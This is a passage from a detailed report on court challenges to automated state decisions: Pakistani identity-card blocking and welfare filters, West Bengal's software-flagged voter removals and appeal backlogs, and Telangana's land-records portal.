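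According to the Sindh High Court in *Abbu Hashim & another Versus Federation of Pakistan & others*, NADRA told the couple in November 2017 that it would unblock the cards within a month. When Hashim tried to withdraw money in June 2019, the month he retired, his bank could not verify his identity. NADRA wanted documents from before 1978, citing an April 2017 interior ministry notification. Hashim had an identity card from 1982, three passports and a certificate of domicile.

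On 19 April 2021 the court quashed both notices and told NADRA to renew the cards within 15 days. The judges held that section 18 allows action after a decision on the notice and gives no interim power to block a card while the holder waits. The ministry had issued its notification under a clause for removing difficulties in applying the Ordinance, and that clause could not create a power that the Ordinance lacked. The notification also did not authorise blocking. It only set out how to clear cards that NADRA had already blocked, and nobody could explain the choice of 1978.

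Hashim's case was easier because NADRA did not allege that his papers were forged. In an earlier case, *Najeebullah v Director NADRA* (2016), NADRA claimed that officials had helped to produce false documents, and the Balochistan High Court left the dispute to a civil court that could examine the evidence. An allegation of forgery can therefore prevent a petitioner from getting a quick remedy, even if the allegation is false.

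By 2026 NADRA had adopted the Sindh court's language but not all of its conditions. In *Abubakar Hassan v Federation of Pakistan and Others* (2026), NADRA's lawyer told the Sindh High Court that it had "digitally impounded" the petitioner's card, not blocked it. NADRA had classified Hassan under "confirmed alien family" after receiving information from Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the country's main intelligence agency. Hassan's lawyer said he was born in Karachi. On 21 May the judges held that intelligence input alone could not establish a "reason to believe", and that undisclosed reports failed the due process test in Article 10A.

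The court declared Hassan entitled to have his card restored and renewed, then sent him to NADRA's verification branch to get it, a referral NADRA had requested as a fallback. The court allowed two weeks and forbade "bottlenecks", but left NADRA free to conduct a lawful inquiry. It also told NADRA to keep the legal position in mind in similar cases, but did not order it to review every card it had blocked in the same way.

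### The Supreme Court and the disagreement in 2026

The Supreme Court's main ruling, in February 2026, concerned a different kind of block, used to enforce a debt. A court in Sindh had ordered NADRA to block the identity card of Agha Abid Majeed Khan, who owed money under a judgment, until he provided security for the debt. The power in question came from Section 51 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lists ways to enforce a judgment and ends with "such other manner as the nature of the relief granted may require".

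*Top court declares CNIC blocking illegal* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that two judges found this too general to support blocking, reasoning that a card had become indispensable to ordinary life. According to the Sindh High Court's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2026), they also warned that the same reading would let a creditor have a debtor's water or electricity cut off. They set aside the order. Other debtors can rely on the ruling except in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where a 2018 rule expressly permits such blocks. The judges did not decide whether that rule is valid.

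The Supreme Court did not consider flags that NADRA raises itself, or what notice NADRA must give. Its description of the identity card is still useful to people affected by such flags. In July 2026, in a case where a magistrate's order had caused a card to be blocked, the Sindh High Court cited a recent Supreme Court ruling on the card's importance and the need for due process.

A month after Hassan's case, the Lahore High Court instead ruled in NADRA's favor. Civil courts in Sialkot had restored the cards of two men, Khalid Khan and Attaullah, whose family a joint committee had declared foreign. Dunya News' *LHC overturns lower court rulings, restores NADRA authority in CNIC cases* (2026) reports that Justice Mohsin Akhtar Kayani set those decisions aside. He held that the person claiming citizenship must prove it, with evidence about their father and grandfather, and that official records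 from before 1979 carry the most weight. Claimants must also go to NADRA's verification board before filing a civil suit or a writ petition. The two men had 30 days to approach the board, which then had 60 days to decide.

Dunya News' *LHC bars civil courts from hearing direct citizenship dispute cases* (2026), apparently about the same judgment, adds that the directions apply to similar pending cases. The ruling therefore affected other people with blocked cards, mostly to their disadvantage, although the 60-day limit could help someone whose case has been pending with officials for years.

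The two approaches differ most over what an existing card proves. A person who bribed an official holds a genuine card, so NADRA has a reasonable case for checking how the holder got it, and the Sindh judges accepted in 2017 that many cards had gone to people who were not entitled to them. But a poor family is unlikely to have land records or school certificates from the 1970s, and the state has already accepted its papers at least once. The Sindh position is fairer during an inquiry, because NADRA can investigate without cutting off a family's access to its bank account. Kayani's remarks about writ petitions may carry less weight than the rest of his judgment, since the case before him began as a civil suit. The Federal Constitutional Court could settle the conflict.

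Other courts have made NADRA check its own records. In October 2025, after a directive from the Lahore High Court's Rawalpindi bench, NADRA's verification board confirmed that Arshad Khan, a tea seller known as "Chaiwala", and his family were citizens. Aaj News (2025) reported that NADRA restored his card and the court closed the case. In July 2026, the Peshawar High Court stopped the deportation of a man named Quaid-i-Azam until NADRA had verified his citizenship, according to Aaj News' *PHC halts deportation of man named Quaid-i-Azam over blocked CNIC* (2026).

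The Peshawar court issued a broader order in a case about 51 people facing deportation. According to TNN, the court told the interior ministry and NADRA to identify Pakistanis who had wrongly received Afghan cards and to share their details with the police, so that officers would not harass or deport them while their applications were pending. Such an order can help people who have never hired a lawyer, provided NADRA carries out the search.

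NADRA sends notices in some cases. Pakistan Today's *NADRA issues notices to suspected CNIC holders* (2026) reported that 1,152 people had two weeks to appear before a board with their documents. The ministry's total of 255,139 cancellations does not show how many of those holders had the same chance. Records of individual blocks are one way to find out. In *Syed Ameer Ali Shah Vs NADRA* (2021), an information commission ordered NADRA to disclose records about impounded cards, and considered it a matter of public importance exactly when, to the second, the status appeared in the database. Comparing that time with the date of the notice would show whether the notice came first.

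### Filters in the Benazir Income Support Programme

The state also uses NADRA's records to help decide who is too well off for welfare. The Benazir Income Support Programme (BISP), which began in 2008, pays a cash stipend to women in poor households. On 24 December 2019 the federal cabinet approved the removal of 820,165 recipients, roughly one in seven based on Newsweek Pakistan's 2016 figure of about 5.4 million.

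These women had qualified through a poverty score. Many poor families have no payslips, so BISP used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from facts an interviewer can record, such as its size and possessions. The Express Tribune reported that a survey of 27 million households in 2010–11 set the cut-off at 16.17. A woman who was or had been married could qualify if her household's score was low enough.

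By 2019 the scores were almost nine years old, and the government argued that some households had since become better off. Instead of scoring everyone again first, it compared recipients with other official records. The filters were fixed rules and involved no machine learning. They removed a woman if she or her husband had travelled abroad, worked for the government, owned a vehicle or had a monthly phone bill above 1,000 rupees. Paying for NADRA's faster executive service could also count against a family. APP's *820,165 undeserving beneficiaries removed from BISP list* gives these figures for the largest groups it describes:

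| Reason for removal | The recipient's own record | Her spouse's record |
|---|---|---|
| One trip abroad | 153,302 | 195,364 |
| More than one trip abroad | 10,476 | 166,319 |
| Government employment | 14,730 | 127,826 |

If each person was counted only once, travel accounts for 64 percent of all removals, and the husband's travel or job accounts for about 60 percent. Only 692 women lost the stipend because they owned a vehicle themselves.

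Sania Nishtar, the prime minister's special assistant who proposed the removals, called the method "forensic data analysis". Daily Pakistan quoted her estimate that it would save 16 billion rupees a year, and she said the aim was to make room for people who deserved support. A government salary is good evidence of a steady income, but a single trip abroad is much weaker evidence, because the traveller may have been a pilgrim whose relatives paid or a labourer who came home with debts. The filters could only detect households that seemed richer, so they did not help families that had become poor since 2011.

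Matching by identity number does not prevent errors in the family tree itself. If NADRA still lists a divorced woman as married, her former husband's trip could end her stipend. The published totals give the number of people each filter removed, but not how many were removed by mistake. Bakhtawar Bhutto-Zardari, whose mother the programme is named after, objected to the rule itself more than to its accuracy. Dawn quoted her complaint that the government had cut women off "for meeting just one of the ridiculous criteria".

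Nishtar promised a new digital survey, with district desks for families who could not complete it. The survey could bring a woman back into the programme, but it would not let her see and correct the record that counted against her, as an appeal would. The government planned to filter the new data as well. The World Bank describes similar filters in the emergency cash programme of 2020 for government jobs, cars and foreign travel, along with NADRA's checks on applicants' families.

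A woman who challenged her removal could prove some facts easily, since a passport shows whether she has travelled. Her legal case would be weaker than Hamdullah's or Hashim's, because they relied on a statute that limits NADRA's powers and requires it to give notice before acting. She would have to persuade a court that due process under Article 10A protects a stipend, and the government could answer that nobody has a right to a stipend. Her best reply would be that officials should have told her which filter had removed her and let her respond before they stopped the payments.

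The expected savings from the BISP removals come to about 19,500 rupees a year for each person removed, which is small compared with the cost of a High Court case. A woman who doesn't know which database caused her removal also has little to put in a petition. A shortage of judgments on the removals would therefore not show that the filters were accurate or that the courts had approved them. The legal questions would remain open for the next programme that uses the filters.

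## Voters flagged by software in West Bengal

In Pakistan, a doubt about one person's record can affect relatives linked to it in NADRA's family tree. In late 2025 the Election Commission of India created similar family links for voters in West Bengal, a state bordering Bangladesh, and its software flagged more than 13 million people whose links looked wrong. About 2.7 million voters lost their place on the roll in the weeks before a state election in April 2026. In *Mostari Banu v. Election Commission of India*, the Supreme Court referred the disputed cases to judges, but it has not decided whether the Commission could lawfully use the flags.

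The flags came from a Special Intensive Revision (SIR), in which every voter has to register again. The Commission began with the state of Bihar in June 2025 and moved to West Bengal and 11 other states and territories that autumn. Voters did not have to produce documents if they could show that they or an older relative had been on the roll after the last such revision, in 2002. The Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said this would shift the burden of proof "from the citizens to the database".

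### How the software compared the rolls

The Reporters' Collective examined internal records and interviewed election officials. Its account of the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission turned the 2002 paper rolls, most of them in Bengali, into data files.
2. Software converted the Bengali names into English spelling.
3. Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling station, typed in the details from the 2025 forms, including the relative each voter had named.
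4. Mapping software searched for the voter or the relative on the 2002 roll. It found no link for about 3.2 million people on the draft roll of 16 December. These "unmapped" voters had to produce one of 13 documents.
5. The software then tested the links it had found, and marked any that broke its rules as a "logical discrepancy".

The Commission did not publish the rules. According to The Reporters' Collective, the software flagged a voter if:

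- the relative's name did not match the 2002 entry;
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- more than six voters had named the same ancestor; or
- the voter's gender did not fit the name.

A list in one of the Supreme Court's orders differs slightly and appears to set the upper limit for a parent at 50 years.

These fixed rules need no machine learning. Programs that read old print usually use it, but the Commission has not disclosed its method. The rules have a sensible purpose, because someone with no right to vote could get onto the roll by naming a stranger from the 2002 list as his father. If several people chose the same stranger, he would seem to have an implausibly large family. But this check also catches a man whose three children and four grandchildren all name him.

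In the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, the same software at first flagged 23.5 million people, or 41 percent of voters. Officials can learn very little about who is ineligible from a test that flags so many people. During the Bihar revision, the Commission had already told the Supreme Court that software for finding duplicate voters varied in accuracy, and that many of the suspected duplicates were different people. It dropped that software in Bihar, then introduced the discrepancy rules a few months later.

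### Errors from Bengali spelling

Many of the flags came from differences in spelling. Members of the Oraon tribal community often write their surname "Xalxo" in English, but the software converted the Bengali version to "Khalkho" and found a mismatch. It also flagged people who had changed "Mohammed" to "Md" or "Sheikh" to "Sk". Some Bengali surnames have an English form that looks quite different, such as Chatterjee for Chattopadhyay. Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* reports that the lawyer and member of parliament Kalyan Banerjee told the Court his son had come under suspicion because Banerjee is the English form of Bandopadhyay.

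Firoza Bibi, a domestic worker in Kolkata who cannot read, may have lost her vote over one letter. The Wire found that her voter card has "Firoja" where her other documents have "Firoza". Bengali script has no separate letter for the sound z, so a program converting her name could reasonably produce either spelling. According to her appeal, nobody had told her why she was removed, so the spelling is only the most likely explanation.

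A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitised rolls were 95 percent or 60 percent accurate. West Bengal had about 76 million voters. Even if the software got 95 percent of relatives' names right, it would flag about 3.8 million people with valid family links if it flagged every error.

A booth-level officer who knows the family can often settle such a case in seconds. On 29 December the state's election office admitted to errors in the digitised rolls and let officials excuse unmapped voters whose names they found on the paper copy. One booth-level officer in Kolkata thought half the people summoned in his area could have stayed at home if he had been free to decide. Another said he gave a notice to everyone the software had flagged, even those flagged over a single syllable, because he did not want to take the risk.

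### Thousands of notices a day

When politicians challenged the notices, the Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices". It said electoral registration officers, the officials who by law prepare each constituency's roll, had signed the notices after application of mind, meaning they had considered each case.

Two of these officers gave The Reporters' Collective a different account, saying that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, they would have less than half a minute for each, including the signature. A senior official in the state election office said that an officer would open the Commission's application, see how many discrepancy notices it had generated for a polling area, and give the command to print them. He said that whether this was application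 of mind was "a question of degree".

The statewide totals support the accounts of the two anonymous officers, which alone would not show what happened across the state. The Commission issued about 14 million notices in 294 constituencies, or roughly 47,600 in each. An officer with two weeks would have to sign about 3,400 a day. District officials had also asked for written guidance on resolving discrepancies but had received none by early January, so even an officer with time to consider a case would have had no standard to apply.

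On this evidence, the decision to summon these voters was largely automated. A notice called the voter to a hearing but did not remove anyone from the roll. The harm from signing notices unread was that people who had voted for decades had to prove they were entitled to vote.

### The Supreme Court's orders

Mostari Banu, a 44-year-old homemaker from a village in Murshidabad district, filed her petition on 10 November 2025, according to casestatus.in's *Mostari Banu vs The Election Commission of India*. The Commission had not yet started flagging discrepancies. The flagging came before the judges through applications in related cases, including one by Derek O'Brien, a member of parliament from the Trinamool Congress, which then governed West Bengal. The state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, asked the Court to let the election go ahead on the existing roll, but the judges declined to halt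 the revision.

In its first main order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), issued on 19 January, the Supreme Court of India told the Commission to display the names of everyone in the discrepancy category at village council, block and city ward offices, and to allow ten more days for documents and objections. Officials had to hear the people affected. A voter could send a representative, even a political party's local agent, with a signed or thumb-printed letter, which helped people who cannot read or who work far from home. But the order required only names on the lists, so a voter could be listed without learning which rule she had broken. The judges did not ask the Commission to publish the rules or test the software.

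By February the hearings had stalled. The Commission and the state government disagreed about whether the officers the state had supplied were senior enough to decide claims. On 20 February the Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between them and, with both sides' agreement, gave the pending claims to judicial officers, who are lower-court judges. The Court used Article 142, its power to make any order needed for complete justice, and declared that each judicial officer's direction would count as the Court's own. It expected the work to take a week or ten days. The Commission could publish a partial roll on 28 February and add supplementary lists later.

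That timetable was too short. Verdictum's *West Bengal SIR* reports that the Court learned on 24 February that 250 judicial officers would need 80 days to decide about 8 million cases. The Court allowed more junior judges to help, along with judicial officers from neighbouring Odisha and Jharkhand. By the end of March they were deciding up to 200,000 cases a day. At that rate, each of the roughly 700 officers would decide about 285 cases in a day, spending just over two minutes on each if they worked ten hours. That is enough time to recognise Chatterjee and Chattopadhyay as the same name, but hardly enough to examine a family's papers and hear from them. The officers were, however, independent of the Commission, and their software had a field for recording reasons.

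The February orders had ruled out appeals to executive officers, so voters whom a judicial officer removed from the roll had nowhere to appeal. On 10 March the Supreme Court of India asked the Chief Justice of the Calcutta High Court to choose former chief justices and judges to sit as appellate tribunals, at the Commission's expense. The Commission set up 19 tribunals on 20 March. In early April the Court told them to look at the full record of each case, including the judicial officer's reasons, and to give those reasons to the parties. It also had a committee of former judges write a common procedure.

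Shrivastava (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*, reports that a tribunal restored Motab Shaikh, a Congress party candidate, to the roll on 5 April because the Commission could not produce any reasons for his removal. He had an urgent hearing because the Supreme Court directed it, but most voters could not get one.

Voting was due on 23 and 29 April. On 13 April the Court considered a petition by 13 people who wanted to be back on the roll while their appeals were pending. Chief Justice Surya Kant said at the hearing that this was "entirely out of the question", according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court Refuses Interim Voting Rights for Deleted Bengal Voters Pending Appeals*. The written order, which the Court uploaded two days later, still gave people with pending appeals no right to vote, but it allowed those who won an appeal by 21 April to vote on the first day and those who won by 27 April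 to vote on the second.

The Supreme Court of India gave two main reasons for not letting excluded voters vote while they appealed. First, the judicial officers' findings had displaced the presumption that a person already on the roll belonged there. Second, if the Court allowed it, people appealing against someone else's inclusion could demand that the other person not vote while that appeal was pending.

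The second reason gives equal weight to two very different mistakes. An ineligible person who votes adds one vote to a constituency's total, but an eligible person who is turned away loses the right to vote in that election, and no later ruling can restore it. The Court could have let both groups vote until the tribunals ruled. It was unwilling to suspend the results, perhaps partly because it had assigned the cases to judicial officers itself and praised their "truly herculean task".

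The cut-off dates helped very few people. The tribunals opened on 13 April with more than 3.4 million appeals already filed. To decide them all by 27 April, each of the 19 tribunals would have had to rule on almost 12,800 a day. On 24 April, between the two days of voting, the Supreme Court of India sent the remaining applicants to the tribunals or the High Court. It also turned away a group of election staff whose own names were missing from the roll, according to News On AIR's *SC declines pleas on WB voter roll deletion* (2026).

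### From 13.6 million flags to 2.7 million removals

The table combines figures from the Court's orders and from the Commission's records.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Voters on the 2024 roll | 76,010,006 |
| Voters in the discrepancy category, 19 January 2026 | about 13,600,000 |
| Objections that judicial officers decided by early April | more than 6,000,000 |
| Voters they found ineligible | 2,716,393 |
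| Appeals of all kinds by 7 August | 3,810,620 |
| Appeals decided by then | 82,782 |
| Decisions that ended with the voter on the roll | 75,443 |

The number of flags changed as the software changed. The Reporters' Collective found 13.1 million in mid-December, and a newspaper reported 9.5 million on 2 January, before the total rose again. Election officials presumably cleared more than half of these voters before the judicial officers took over, but the orders do not explain the drop to 6 million. Judicial officers also handled the unmapped voters, so not everyone they removed had been flagged for a discrepancy. The Commission's records give a slightly higher total of 2,728,500 removals.

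Even if every removed voter was ineligible and had been in the discrepancy category, only one flag in five would have been correct. The real share must be lower, because the tribunals have already reinstated some of those voters.

The flags account for only part of the fall in the number of voters. Prasenjit Bose, a Congress politician who has petitioned the Supreme Court, says more than 5.8 million names disappeared earlier, when the Commission collected the forms. Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* gives the total in Bose's petition as more than 9 million, including the 2.7 million.

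Muslims appear to have lost their votes far more often than others. Based on surnames in the Commission's deletion lists, The Wire classified 70 percent of the people removed after adjudication as Muslim, compared with about 24 percent of the state's electorate. Surnames are an imperfect guide to religion, but misclassification could hardly explain so wide a gap. The Reporters' Collective found a similar pattern in the flags. Districts with many Muslim residents, such as Malda and Murshidabad, had few unmapped voters at first, but discrepancies were concentrated there once the new rules applied. The rules do not mention religion, and the Commission's intent cannot be inferred from the numbers. But abbreviations such as "Md" and "Sk" are common in Muslim names, so a strict name match would affect Muslims more even if nobody intended it. A petitioner could make that argument under the equality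 guarantee in Article 14.

### How long the appeals will take

The tribunals decided 82,782 appeals in the 116 days from their opening on 13 April to 7 August, an average of 714 a day. The time they would need for the rest depends on which appeals they hear. The Commission and the petitioners' lawyers disagree about how many appeals came from excluded voters, so the table shows both counts. In the second and third rows, every appeal decided so far is treated as coming from an excluded voter, which gives the shortest estimate of the wait.

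| Appeals to be decided | Number left | Time at 714 a day |
|---|---|---|
| All appeals | 3,727,838 | 14.3 years |
| Excluded voters' appeals, by the Commission's count | about 2,117,000 | 8.1 years |
| Excluded voters' appeals, by the petitioners' count | about 617,000 | 2.4 years |

The tribunals have not sped up. The Commission told the Court in September that they had decided 102,231 appeals, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026), and in late November a petitioners' lawyer still put the total at about 100,000.

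On 11 August the Supreme Court said it could not set a deadline for the tribunals (Jain 2026, *West Bengal SIR*). Two weeks later it said the tribunals should decide every appeal before the 2029 national election. To do so, they would have to work more than five times as fast as they did up to August.

Waiting times also depend on where a person lives. Purulia district had 14,990 appeals, and the tribunals had decided nearly a quarter of them. In Murshidabad, Mostari Banu's district, they had decided 487 of roughly 593,000.

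### What the 91 percent shows

Of the appeals decided by 7 August, 91 percent ended with the voter on the roll. This does not establish that the same share of all 2.7 million removals was wrong, which would mean almost 2.5 million people lost their votes by mistake.

The decided cases are not a random sample. The tribunals may have started with the simplest files, or with those a lawyer had prepared and pursued. People with good documents were probably also more likely to appeal. The Wire acknowledges the problem but says there is no obvious reason for the undecided files to contain fewer genuine voters. That may be right, but nobody can tell without a random sample.

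The figure also includes both appeals against exclusion from the roll and appeals against inclusion, according to a footnote in the Commission's records. Some of the 75,443 people may therefore never have left the roll, and may be counted because a tribunal rejected someone else's objection to their inclusion.

Results varied widely between districts too. In seven districts, no decision had ended in exclusion. In Birbhum, 173 decisions ended with the voter on the roll and 1,091 with the voter off it, and Paschim Medinipur had a similar split. The tribunals there may have heard more objections or judged the same evidence more strictly.

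A much lower error rate would still be serious. If one removal in five was wrong, more than 540,000 eligible people were unable to vote in April. The Commission could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the results of excluded voters' appeals separately, or the Court could have the tribunals decide a random sample of a few thousand of these appeals.

Some of the pending appeals describe removals that are hard to justify. Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant in Kolkata, received a notice saying that his father's name did not match the 2002 roll. He brought his father's 2002 entry, including its serial number, to the hearing, but was still removed from the roll. Md Shamim Akhtar, a retired air force officer with a passport and his own entry on the 2002 roll, says he received neither a notice nor a hearing. These are the appellants' accounts, and no tribunal has ruled on them yet. If Akhtar's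 account is accurate, his removal breached natural justice regardless of how the judicial officer assessed his papers.

### The dispute over who appealed

In August, Gopal Sankaranarayanan, a lawyer for some of the petitioners, told the Supreme Court that only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals came from people who wanted their names back on the rolls, and that the other 80 percent challenged someone else's inclusion. Bose cited a press report in which a state official gave similar figures and said the Commission itself had filed more than 2 million appeals.

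In September, according to Jain, the Commission told the Court that excluded voters had filed more than 2.2 million appeals and people challenging inclusions had filed 1.6 million. On these figures, about four in five of the removed voters appealed, compared with about one in four on the petitioners' figures.

Constituency records give some reason to doubt the Commission's count of appeals. The Wire identified 20 constituencies where judicial officers had removed 347,020 people but the tribunals had received only 61,881 appeals of any kind, so at least 285,000 of those removed did not appeal. If 2.2 million of the 2.7 million removed voters did appeal, only about 516,000 did not, and these 20 constituencies would contain more than half of them. In the other 274, nine out of ten removed voters would have had to appeal. That seems unlikely because many of them cannot read or were never told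 why they had been removed. The Commission's total may include repeat filings, or appeals by people removed at an earlier stage.

The Commission's role as an appellant is contentious. It had agreed to let judicial officers decide the claims, and they kept roughly 3.3 million people on the roll. The 1.61 million appeals against inclusion amount to almost one for every two of those voters. Shrivastava (2026), in *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals*, reports that the Commission defended the appeals by citing the Supreme Court's orders. One of those orders, from 6 April, mentions that Commission authorities might appeal, but appeals on this scale take up the time of the same tribunals that excluded voters are waiting for.

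### The Bihar judgment and the undecided question

In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar and accepted that the Commission can examine citizenship when it prepares the rolls. The Commission's lawyer later argued that the Court had reviewed every step of the process and approved it. Roy's *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* reports the judges' response at a hearing about voters in Delhi on 28 October. Justice Joymalya Bagchi pointed out that the Commission had not initially used the discrepancy category in Bihar. The Court had allowed it in West Bengal as an interim arrangement and had not ruled on its legality.

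Bagchi made these remarks orally and said they were not conclusive. Because of them, the Commission cannot cite the Bihar judgment as approval of its software, but they are not a finding for the petitioners that the software was unlawful.

When the Court takes up the question, it will have to consider what election law allows. The Commission can point to its October 2025 directive, which let registration officers open an inquiry whenever they had a doubt about an existing voter. The petitioners can reply that the doubt must be the officer's own. An officer who prints whatever notices the software has prepared is in much the same position as the police commissioner in the 1951 cinema case, who had followed the government's instructions. The legality requirement is a further problem for the Commission, because it did not publish its rules and changed them during the revision.

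If the Court struck down the category now, a possibility Krishnan raises, the people removed could argue that they would never have had to prove anything without an unlawful flag. The Commission would answer that a judicial officer had separately found each of them ineligible. The state election is also over. Roy's *SIR did not affect electoral results* reports that O'Brien has asked for fresh polls in 31 seats, and that the Commission opposes them because it says the revision did not affect the results. The longer the Court takes, the less a ruling against the Commission could help those who missed the vote.

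### The order of November 2026

On 23 November the Court finally told the tribunals to hear excluded voters' appeals first and to put off the challenges to inclusion, which it said did not involve "any urgency" (Roy, *West Bengal SIR*). It also told the Commission to increase the strength of the tribunals and find them more convenient premises in Kolkata. No later order had come to light by early December.

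This is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning on 13 April, when it refused to let excluded people vote while their appeals were pending, partly because objectors could then ask it to bar voters whose inclusion they had challenged. If a challenge to someone's inclusion can wait, the Court could also have distinguished between the two kinds of appeal before the election.

The order prioritizes appeals from Kolkata, which is due to hold city elections in December. Prashant Bhushan, another lawyer for the petitioners, said more than 200,000 people in the city had been excluded and asked the judges to consider letting them vote, according to Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*. The judges offered them faster hearings. At the tribunals' rate up to August, 200,000 appeals would take about nine months.

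Bhushan also warned that people missing from the roll could lose their food rations. Bagchi answered that the case concerned only the electoral roll, and in August the Court had told people with this complaint to go to the Calcutta High Court. But a senior state official told The Telegraph, a Kolkata newspaper, that removed voters who had not appealed would receive no benefits under any government scheme. The 15-day period for appeals ended months ago. Firoza Bibi appealed in time but is still waiting for a decision, and she has put off applying for a state payment of 3,000 rupees a month until her name is back on the roll.

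## Digitised land records in India and Pakistan

In India and Pakistan, a name in the land register is only evidence of who owns a plot, and a civil court can find that somebody else does. The register therefore has less legal force than West Bengal's electoral roll, which settled who could vote there in April 2026. But governments have put land registers online and made registrars and banks rely on them, so a wrong entry can stop an owner from selling or borrowing long before a court considers who owns the land. The systems store records and apply fixed rules, and none is known to use machine learning.

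### Evidence of ownership and proof of ownership

India has presumptive title, so the state does not guarantee that the person named in its register owns the land. Some countries do give this guarantee, which is called conclusive title. As the Supreme Court of India explained in *Samiullah versus The State of Bihar & Ors* (2025), the Registration Act 1908 requires officials to register documents, not ownership. If a man sells a field that belongs to his cousin, the registrar can record the deed correctly and the buyer may still not own the field. Careful buyers therefore trace the earlier deeds, sometimes back more than 30 years. According to the Court, property disputes make up about 66 percent of all civil cases.

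The revenue department keeps a separate record of who holds each plot. Mutation is the change an official makes to that record after a sale, inheritance, gift or court decree. It does not transfer ownership, but until it happens the old holder's name stays on the record that banks and tax offices consult. Pakistan also separates registration from mutation. PIDE (2024), an economics research institute in Islamabad, explains that a buyer who has registered a deed still needs a mutation to make the purchase fully effective, and that the system does not provide conclusive titles.

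The law usually presumes that entries in land records are correct until someone proves otherwise. If a typist leaves out an owner's name, the owner must therefore prove that the record is wrong, even though the state made the mistake.

### How an entry can stop a sale

Telangana's current land law, set out in The Telangana Gazette's *Telangana Bhu Bharati (Record of Rights in Land) Act, 2025* (2025), describes a sale of farmland in these steps:

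1. The parties book an appointment through a government website.
2. They take the deed, their affidavits and the passbook that lists the seller's land to the tahsildar, the local revenue officer, who also acts as registrar for farmland.
3. The tahsildar compares the deed with the electronic record. If the details match and no law prohibits the sale, he must register it.
4. He immediately moves the land from the seller's account to the buyer's.

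The state's previous system, a portal called Dharani that opened in 2020, also combined registration with mutation, so the buyer did not have to apply for mutation separately. The danger is in the third step, because the state keeps a list of land that nobody may sell, such as government land and plots under a court's stay. If a private plot is listed by mistake, the tahsildar will refuse the deed without examining who owns the plot. That refusal is an automated decision in the sense used here, even though the software only looks up a plot.

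Under Dharani, officials had no option on the portal to remove a plot from the restricted list, even if a tahsildar accepted that it was there by accident. South First's *Congress government brings Bhu Bharathi to replace BRS’ Dharani* (2024) reported that 18 lakh (1.8 million) acres had moved into a "restricted" category under the system. Some of that land may belong there, so the figure does not measure mistakes.

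### Aadhaar and caste in the property register

The first lawsuits about Dharani concerned the information Telangana demanded from property owners. In autumn 2020 the state began listing every house, flat and other non-agricultural property, and required a listing for any later sale or inheritance. It asked owners for their caste, their Aadhaar numbers and those of their relatives. Two lawyers, Saaketh Kasibhatla and Gopal Sharma, filed public interest petitions, and several property owners brought their own cases.

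On 3 November 2020 Chief Justice Raghvendra Singh Chauhan and Justice B. Vijaysen Reddy ordered the state not to insist on these details for non-agricultural property. According to BnB Legal's *HC Directs Telangana Not To Insist On Aadhaar To Upload Property Details*, the judges noted that the portal required an Aadhaar number although the state's 2020 land records Act did not. Their reasoning was a straightforward use of the legality requirement.

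In an affidavit reported by Deccan Chronicle, the state's chief secretary replied that Aadhaar and caste details were optional and that the state collected Aadhaar numbers to provide subsidies. Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act covers subsidies, but a person selling a flat is not asking for one.

Meanwhile, people could not register sales of non-agricultural property. On 10 December the advocate general told the judges that the government had taken their order as a stay on all such registrations. That explanation is doubtful. According to LatestLaws, a petitioner's lawyer pointed out that the state had itself stopped these registrations on 7 September, eight weeks before the order. The News Minute reported that the chief minister had announced they would resume on 23 November.

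In *Saaketh Kasibhatla and The State of Telangana* (2020), the Telangana High Court clarified that it had stayed only the demand for details on Dharani. It let the state register deeds through its older computer system, which already had detailed rules, and require online appointments. The court also recorded the state's undertaking not to insist on Aadhaar numbers, caste or family details. If a property had no tax number, officials had to assign one within two days, so that a gap in the state's own records would not block a sale.

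A week later the judges found that the user manual still told buyers, sellers and witnesses to disclose their Aadhaar numbers, which breached the undertaking. They ordered the state to remove references to Aadhaar and caste from the manual and the registration software, and to halt bookings until it had updated the manual, according to Sakshi Post's *Telangana HC Orders State Govt To Remove Aadhaar, Caste Details* (2020). Officials could accept other proof of identity.

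These interim orders worked better than most orders in the ration and voter cases, partly because the judges could check compliance by reading a manual, without having to find out how often a program made mistakes or which families it had harmed.

### Y. Jaihind Reddy and the 21 faults

The most detailed judicial account of Dharani's problems came from a case in which Y. Jaihind Reddy and other petitioners sought certified copies of land documents, including sale deeds registered through the portal. The tahsildar replied in November 2022 that his office had uploaded scans, given the originals to the buyers and kept no spare copies, and that the 2020 Act contained no guidance on issuing copies.

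In *Y. Jaihind Reddy vs. The State of Telangana*, decided on 25 April 2023, Justice K. Lakshman of the Telangana High Court pointed out that the Act defined a certified copy as one taken from Dharani, so officials could not refuse to issue one. He had already asked for an affidavit from the head of the revenue department, but a district collector filed one instead, and it did not explain how anyone could apply for a copy. Lakshman then summoned the state's chief commissioner of land administration, who appeared the next day and told him that people could now apply online. The judge closed the petitions on that basis. He gave officials eight weeks to answer the petitioners' applications and required them to give specific reasons for any refusal.

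He then listed 21 problems with the portal and the 2020 Act that regularly came before him. Several concerned survey numbers, which identify plots on government maps and can each cover land belonging to several owners. The table gives some of the problems and what they would mean for a landowner.

| Problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Officials could not delete a survey number that they had wrongly listed as prohibited or government land | The owner cannot sell |
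| Officials listed a whole survey number when a lawsuit concerned only part of it | Neighbours outside the dispute cannot sell either |
| Nobody could add a missing survey number | The owner has no entry to sell from |
| Joint owners could not divide their land on the portal | Each depends on the others |
| Officials refused applications with the single word "rejected" | The owner cannot tell what to correct |

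Officials rejected an application from an illiterate farmer in the rural district of Adilabad to correct her data because she had used the wrong online form. Lakshman wrote that the state could not expect her to choose the right one, and that people like her would end up paying brokers, which would defeat the purpose of the portal. He suggested that the screen direct applicants to the correct form.

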